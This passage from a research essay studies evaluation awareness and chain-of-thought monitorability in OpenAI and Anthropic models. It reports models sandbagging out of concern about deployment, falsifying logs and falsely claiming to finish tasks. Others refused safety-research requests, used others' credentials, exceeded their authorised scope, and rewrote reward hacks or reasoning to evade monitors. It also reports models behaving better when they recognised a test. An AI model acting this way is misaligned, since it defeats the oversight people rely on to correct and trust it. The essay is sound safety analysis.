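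OpenAI's reassuring results don't rule out that the accidental grading made its models less likely to say they were being tested. The tests OpenAI describes cover things like hints, cheating and destructive actions, so a model could stop making such remarks without scoring lower. These remarks are also probably much more common than admissions of wanting power, so a grader that marked them down even slightly would have had many more chances to discourage them than in the reviewer's example.

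The companies could check this without any further training. They could collect saved episodes in which the model mentioned being tested, delete the remark, and have the original grader score both versions. If the scores were the same on average, the grader probably put little direct pressure on such remarks. If the shorter versions scored higher, the companies would know that they had trained against verbalized evaluation awareness, and roughly how strongly. Comparing the rate of such remarks in affected and unaffected areas would be less informative, because office tasks and science problems differ in how much they look like tests.

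Without such a check, we can't tell from the incidents whether grading a production model's reasoning leads it to hide its awareness of tests. The incidents do make a transcript that never mentions testing slightly weaker evidence that the model was unaware of being tested, especially for models with 8% exposure. Anthropic guards against evaluation awareness mainly by monitoring use of Mythos Preview inside the company, where the tasks are real.

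### Other ways training can shape reasoning

Reasoning could become less informative even if a developer eliminated accidental grading. Early in training, Anthropic teaches its models to imitate transcripts from earlier Claude models, which learned from still earlier ones. Some of the first models in this chain had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning, and later models may have learned to do the same. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also made an exception to its usual rule and selected some of the transcripts using filters that had access to the reasoning.

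Training can also affect reasoning through the spillover from outputs that Drori and colleagues described. Mythos Preview's messages to users occasionally contain text that resembles its private reasoning. Training that makes those messages more agreeable may therefore make the private reasoning more agreeable too.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that this kind of spillover has had a larger effect than the accidents. He thinks Claude models write down noticeably less of their thinking than OpenAI's models, largely because Claude models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output. He also expects pressure on the reasoning to mainly affect what a model writes when it doesn't need to, with less effect on its ability to solve hard problems without writing. Written signs of evaluation awareness may be especially affected, since a model can often recognise a test without working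 through several steps.

Redwood's reviewer likewise thinks that inherited habits and spillover could easily have mattered more than the small amount of grading at OpenAI. He warns campaigners and company staff against focusing too much on banning training on reasoning, because a ban might not be enough to keep the reasoning informative.

### What the developers now do

OpenAI says it aims to avoid applying strong optimisation pressure directly to the chain of thought, which still allows weak or indirect pressure. Guan and colleagues say the company will report monitorability in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models as long as monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy. Redwood hopes the automated scan will prevent further accidents, but a scan for graded reasoning would not detect spillover.

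Anthropic says it follows a broader rule and doesn't train directly against its reinforcement learning monitors, its alignment audits or the monitors it uses after deployment. It does act on what they find. If an audit reveals a problem, the company builds a simple test that reproduces it and uses the test to compare possible remedies. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source that resembles neither the test nor the audit. The company doesn't use the audit to choose or train the remedy, so it can later use the audit to check whether the remedy generalised.

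This is close to rejecting models that fail a test without training them to pass it. It still creates some selection pressure, because Anthropic keeps changing its training in response to the same audits. The company tries to limit this by looking for the cause of a problem before trying to fix it. When its models refused too many requests about AI safety research, it found that certain stylistic features of prompts triggered the refusals. It then rebalanced the training data responsible for them, without training on safety research itself. It has left some issues alone, including the models' tendency to act as whistleblowers, because it hasn't investigated their causes thoroughly enough.

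Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview could hide reward hacking from its training monitor. It gave the model transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably detected and asked it to make them less detectable. After one attempt, no transcript fell below the level at which Anthropic would have treated the hack as a severe issue in training. About 40% did when the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. Anthropic considers this second condition unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train against the monitor. That reasoning depends on keeping the monitor out of the reward, and the same kind of separation failed for the chain of thought in 8% of episodes.

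### The fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had earlier reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to damage monitorability meaningfully. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that monitorability had fallen compared with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease substantial.

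The immediate cause of most of the fall is that Astra writes less before it answers, and sometimes writes nothing, so the monitor has less to read. In several tests the gap largely closes when OpenAI compares reasoning of the same, longer length, but in two it doesn't. One of those two adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra presents the conclusion as independent. Astra's final answers on this test are more open about the influence than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a monitor that reads only the answers does better with Astra than with Sol.

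OpenAI has not established why Astra writes less or why it has so much more control over what it writes. When a user adds an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words, Astra complies in 60.9% of cases where its reasoning is about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to. Astra's control over its reasoning rose more during reinforcement learning than that of earlier models, and the rise was correlated with an improved ability to do tasks without written reasoning. This could mean that Astra relies less on its reasoning and so can vary what it writes more freely, but OpenAI is still investigating.

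The company is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the reasoning took place. If so, the largest fall in monitorability it has reported happened without direct grading, the mistake developers have tried hardest to avoid. Indirect pressure, such as spillover from graded answers, remains possible.

Some outsiders have focused on Astra's design instead. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) describes concern about looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation between written words. The experts mainly worried that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural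 changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

The fall also complicates OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor judged the chain of thought, so some of the difference could come from Astra's reasoning being less revealing. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Astra also did much better in tests that OpenAI scored on actions alone.

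Statements of evaluation awareness moved in the opposite direction, appearing in 9.6% of Astra's attempts at these coding tasks and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model's reasoning can therefore become less informative about its misbehaviour while mentioning evaluation more often, so developers have to measure these mentions separately to know whether training has suppressed them.

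## Production models known to behave differently under test

Anthropic and OpenAI graded reasoning by accident, but they have also deliberately chosen how to train models that recognise tests. Anthropic trained one Claude model on scenarios much like its own alignment tests, then left such scenarios out when it trained a later one. OpenAI trained o3 first for capability and then for alignment, and measured how often the model reasoned about graders at each stage. These cases are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because many other things changed at the same time, but they have the advantage that nobody intentionally trained the models to behave differently under test.

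### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots and then tested it on similar ones. In one test, the model plays an assistant that has been leaking its company's techniques to students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan may soon reveal this, but that it could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 such scenes, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 also remarked in over 80% of the scenes that it seemed to be in a test.

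Outside testers saw the same behaviour. In UK AISI's scenarios, a pre-release version mentioned being evaluated 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. When UK AISI asked it directly to tell tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models. Training therefore seems to have made the model more likely to mention that it might be in a test, but not much better at recognising one. Apollo Research found that the model was sometimes more honest when its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated, and could not rule out that this awareness partly explained its low rate of deception.

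Anthropic used steering to find out how much the good results depended on the model recognising that it was being tested. It tried 14 vectors, including a feature for fake or suspicious content and the difference between "a fictional scenario" and "a real scenario". All of them made the model remark on testing less often, and some also raised misbehaviour on the honeypots, to 8% or 9% at most. Steering with ten random features at the same strength had less effect on the remarks and caused no misbehaviour, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the rise.

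The highest of 14 results on only 100 scenes probably overstates what a typical vector does. The steering may also have left some recognition in place, which would make the figures too low. On 50 scenes about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test every time, and steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, but misbehaviour stayed at zero on scenes about financial crimes.

When the steered model did misbehave, it mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. In the compliance scene, the unsteered model never mentioned a test but refused to delete the files, while the steered model deleted them. This suggests that unstated awareness contributed to the refusal, though the vector may instead have damaged the model's reasoning.

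An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less often than the final model and misbehaved slightly more. Steering raised its misbehaviour much further, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's conduct in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. That is plausible, but the final model may have stayed steadier partly because steering didn't remove all of its awareness of being tested. It still made some remarks about testing under steering, whereas almost every vector eliminated the snapshot's.

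### Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it never trained the model on prompts resembling honeypots. It also removed other training material that it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness, but added nothing to discourage that awareness directly. To teach the model to behave ethically, it used chat requests in which an unethical shortcut would solve the user's problem, and it kept agentic scenarios for testing.

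Stated awareness was lower in an early snapshot than in Sonnet 4.5, but rose during training to about the same level. Anthropic can't fully explain the rise, but suspects training that taught the model to think about why a user had sent a prompt, which could easily lead it to consider testing as a motive. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn takes the rise as evidence that awareness emerges from modern training in general, not just from one company's badly chosen scenarios.

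Steering the models away from recognising tests changed Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's. The table covers the agentic tests and Anthropic's automated audits, in which another model stages conversations to look for misbehaviour. A dash means Anthropic reported no steering result for that model.

| Test | Misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 when steered | Misbehaviour in Opus 4.5 when steered |
|---|---|---|
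| Synthetic honeypots | Rose from 0% to 8–9% at most | – |
| Research sabotage | Rose from 0% to a few per cent | No change |
| Crime scenarios | Stayed at 0% | No change |
| Blackmail | – | Slight rise with some vectors |
| Automated audits | Clear rise with some vectors | Modest rise, partly matched by random features |

The honeypots, which produced the clearest effect in Sonnet 4.5, do not appear in the Opus 4.5 results. On research sabotage, the difference is one or a few responses out of 50. Anthropic says the experiments are not directly comparable, because the vectors and tests differed, but judges that awareness had a noticeably weaker effect on Opus 4.5.

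Anthropic steered the two models differently, which may account for some of the difference in results. For Sonnet 4.5, it chose the strength that made effects most visible without ruining the output. For Opus 4.5, it steered only at the middle layer, at a fixed strength of a quarter of the activations' average size. In *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, Hua recommends steering several layers until the model no longer mentions tests, which he thinks would give more confidence that unstated awareness had fallen too. A critic replied that a larger model may be better at using its awareness without stating it, and that strong steering could instead suppress other traits that make the model speak up.

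The training data doesn't isolate one cause either, because Anthropic removed the honeypots and also changed the material that taught good conduct. Hua could not tell whether Anthropic had made other changes to reduce awareness. He guesses that the chat examples gave the model less need to think about tests as a reminder to behave well. If so, adding those examples mattered more than removing the honeypots. The models also differ in size and in the rest of their training.

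Opus 4.5 shows why developers shouldn't measure success by the rate of stated awareness. That rate barely changed, but the available evidence suggests that the model's behaviour depended less on recognising tests.

### Metagaming before and after o3's alignment training

In a March 2026 study, OpenAI found that o3's remarks about alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment evaluations during capabilities training. The model made no such remarks on tests of ability, although metagaming in general became more common on both.

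Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The model also got no better at distinguishing tests from real use when researchers asked it afterwards, which matches UK AISI's finding about Sonnet 4.5. Both models seem to have become more inclined to think about testing, although Hobbhahn attributes the change mostly to alignment training in Sonnet 4.5 and to capabilities training in o3.

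OpenAI then compared a model from late in the capabilities training with the released o3, which had also undergone alignment training. It reports very different results for three tests.

| Test | Metagaming, late capabilities stage | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late capabilities stage | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
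| Sandbagging on questions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

In the coding test, the model may falsely claim to have finished an impossible task. Alignment training hardly changed how often the model reasoned about graders in this test. On the sandbagging test, where a high score would block deployment, the released model metagamed more than twice as often and also underperformed more often. OpenAI thinks the model's concern about deployment or restrictions on its abilities at least partly motivated this behaviour.

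At least two explanations fit the apparent success on the log test. Before alignment training, the model usually falsified the log, and in about half of all attempts it reasoned about graders or oversight. One explanation is that training repaired the model by teaching it to report the true values because it should. The model would then have much less reason to wonder whether anyone would notice a false value, so both rates would fall, and it would remain honest when it believed nobody was checking.

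Alternatively, the model may have learned that graders reward honesty in scenarios like this one. It would then no longer need to work out the right answer in writing, and both rates would fall in the same way. But its honesty would still depend on a belief about the grader, and it might falsify a log if it thought the rules were different. OpenAI notes that a model can get through alignment training by slightly changing its beliefs about what earns a reward, without adopting the intended motive.

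The other two tests suggest, indirectly, that alignment training did not remove the model's general habit of metagaming. They also suggest that the model did not learn to hide such reasoning everywhere, since it wrote more of it on the sandbagging test. They do not establish what happened with the logs.

Changes in vocabulary also make measurement harder. During capabilities training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, and the researchers discovered this only through extensive reading. If a judge model missed these terms, the measured rate of metagaming could fall when only the wording had changed.

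OpenAI steered o3 and the late capabilities version using several sets of prompt pairs, including those from Hua and colleagues, but the results were inconclusive. On some tests, steering the model towards evaluation and steering it towards deployment both removed misaligned actions. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the contrast between evaluation and deployment is the wrong concept for this model, whose behavior may depend more on what earns a reward in a given scenario.

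### Testing whether honesty depends on the grader

A later collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo measured that dependence by changing what the model believes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on generated documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that graders reward a certain feature, such as a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then calculated

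grader gap = (rate of the feature when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the grader opposes it)

For example, if the first copy used the feature in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. The opposing preference matters because a model told only that graders like a feature might assume users like it too.

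The researchers applied this method to several stages of a capabilities run for o3, and the gap tended to grow as training went on. In a version about honesty, the documents described graders as rewarding either honest failure or covert rule-breaking. Early in training, the model's belief about what graders reward hardly affected its answers on log falsification, but later it affected them heavily. As a check, the researchers measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its gap on the Python feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

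All the o3 versions in this study came before safety training, so the results don't explain why the released model improved. Repeating the measurement on two copies of the released model could help explain it. If o3 still falsified logs when it believed that graders wanted this and the leadership didn't, its good score would be a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere. If both copies stayed honest, it would be more likely that the behavior had been repaired. The developer would train only the copies, so the measurement wouldn't affect the released model's weights.

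Højmark and colleagues also warn that training against misbehaviour may teach a model only what graders reward, without changing its preferences. This is a problem for any developer that uses prompts imitating deployment to close the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment, because the model may learn that graders now check such prompts too.

### When a model behaves worse in the test

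Tests can make a model look worse than it behaves in real use, though developers usually worry about the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in an OpenAI safety test with their behaviour in comparable situations from real use. The test checks whether an agent respects a warning it comes across during a long task. All six models did worse in the test.

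Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on the study, puts the differences at 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models stated in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But awareness alone doesn't seem to have caused the gap. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated didn't change its performance significantly. Its performance improved substantially when the researchers named the correct objective and got worse when they named a wrong one.

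The pattern was the same when models guessed the objective themselves. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% when they mistook the scene for a test of resistance to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions are used to take over an agent. Presumably they treated the warning as one of those instructions. The researchers could match test cases with real ones only roughly, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The experiment with stated objectives is better evidence about the cause.

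Training on this gap without understanding it could do harm. If a developer assumed the test rate was better and trained the model to match it in real use, the model would ignore more warnings from real users. Training the model to pass the test would be safer, but might mainly teach it to recognise what the test measures. Rewriting the test so that the warning doesn't look like an attack would be better, and requires no change to the model.

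### System cards in 2026

Companies' reports since Opus 4.5 describe more evaluation awareness and give mixed evidence about its effects. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* relays Anthropic's finding that steering that model against awareness modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than in tests, or that reasoning about whether a request is a test may be one of the ways it recognises misuse, in which case it would reason the same way with real users. In the second case, removing that reasoning would make the model less safe. The steering also affected unstated awareness much less than stated awareness.

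The Claude Opus 4.8 system card reports that Opus 4.8 stated its awareness of being evaluated more often than Opus 4.7 or Claude Mythos Preview did, but Anthropic still rated the overall alignment risk as very low. An outside review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness. It adds that most of the models that judged Opus 4.8 came from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

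By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting how often evaluation awareness seemed to affect a model's choices. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activations connect recognition of a test to something the model did. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the other test results for evaluation awareness.

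An outside experiment gives a rough estimate of how much less a model cheats when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a coding honeypot with and without a line describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

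The author did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and has since softened the post's title. The added line also told the model roughly what the benchmark measured. Given what Hsu and Arnesen found, this information may have mattered more than being told it was a test. But other observations support the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on a set of honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to be exploitable. Overall, it seemed to exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5.

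OpenAI's newer models show a similar trend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, evaded chain-of-thought monitoring more successfully. The two models scored about the same on most alignment evaluations, which he argues is bad news if the tests have become easier to recognise. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

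### The costs of leaving a gap untrained

Keeping a signal out of training preserves it as evidence, but it may leave users with a worse-behaved model. The hypothetical model misbehaves in 40% of deployment-like cases. Suppose training on the signal has an even chance of lowering the real rate to 10% and an even chance of only teaching the model to recognise the developer's prompts, which would leave the rate at 40%. The expected rate is then 25%, so on this measure alone the developer should train on the signal. But the developer could then no longer tell before release whether users face a rate of 10% or 40%. This matters a great deal if the misbehaviour is sabotage, but little if it is excessive flattery.

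Test results also become harder to interpret the longer models continue to behave differently under test. Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions only twice in about 52,000 prompts from the agentic misalignment tests. Because these tests trigger so much evaluation awareness, Anthropic no longer treats them as its main evidence about this risk. Hobbhahn says that evaluations now take much longer to build because they have to seem real to the model. Apollo had to invent a different setting for one evaluation because OpenAI's o4-mini did not accept any name for its successor other than GPT-5.

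The gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in deployment may also grow if the developer leaves it alone, because capabilities training can make a model think about testing more, as it did with o3. OpenAI saw more reasoning about the reward process when it gave safety-trained models further capabilities training, though it hasn't studied this in depth. It also points out that developers turn misbehaviour caught in deployment into new evaluations and then try to improve the scores. This process could favour models that behave badly only when they expect no monitoring, because they would get caught less often. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues produced a similar effect in a model organism with rewards that covered only monitored sessions.

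These problems are reasons to address a gap, but they don't show that the developer should put the signal into the loss or the reward.

### Other uses of the signal

A developer can first use the signal to find the cause. Anthropic compared snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 and found that features for fake and fictional content had become more active on its alignment tests. It also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. A model gives every possible next token a score, and Anthropic generated text from the combined scores

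amplified = new + α × (new − old)

where *new* and *old* are the two models' scores. With α at 0 this is just the new model, and with α at 1 the difference between the models counts twice. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier in its answers, sometimes in scenes where Sonnet 4.5 itself had not mentioned one. A developer could use the same method on successive snapshots to notice a growing habit while it was still rare.

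Once the developer finds a likely cause, it can change the training data, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.5. The signal still shapes the model, but through a few decisions about whole categories of data instead of a reward on each response, so the model gets far less information about how to evade the measurement. However, the remedy may be imprecise. Anthropic considers its changes only partly effective, and it couldn't be certain which part of the training had caused the remaining awareness.

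Going back to an earlier snapshot and training again is more drastic. Opus 4.5's early snapshot would have been a possible starting point, because it mentioned tests less than Sonnet 4.5 did. But if the later data caused the rise in mentions, reusing it would probably bring the rise back. The developer might also lose real improvements. Sonnet 4.5's earlier snapshot, for example, mentioned tests less than the final model but behaved worse, especially under steering. A developer who restarts until the gap disappears also selects for models that hide it, as the calculation about strong schemers showed.

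Developers can also gather evidence from real use, where there is no test to recognise. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had staff use early versions for ordinary programming and ran a monitor on about 10% of the models' actions. The monitor found no surprising differences from the test results. OpenAI has started to track the gap between its safety tests and production, and gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, these audits found models that had used other people's credentials to complete a task or fabricated records without telling the user. A pilot inside the company is safer than a public release, but staff may not make the same requests as outsiders, and rare failures may not appear.

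If none of this resolves the doubt, the developer can limit who uses the model and what it may do, or withhold it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a model protects the public and puts no training pressure on any signal, but it is expensive and does not fix the model. OpenAI's next release in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the previous release, GPT-6 Astra.

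The decision to withhold also depends on the developer seeing a problem. GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its authority in tests. A model that did so only in real use would have passed those tests, and OpenAI could have caught it beforehand only with some other measurement that the model had not learned to satisfy.
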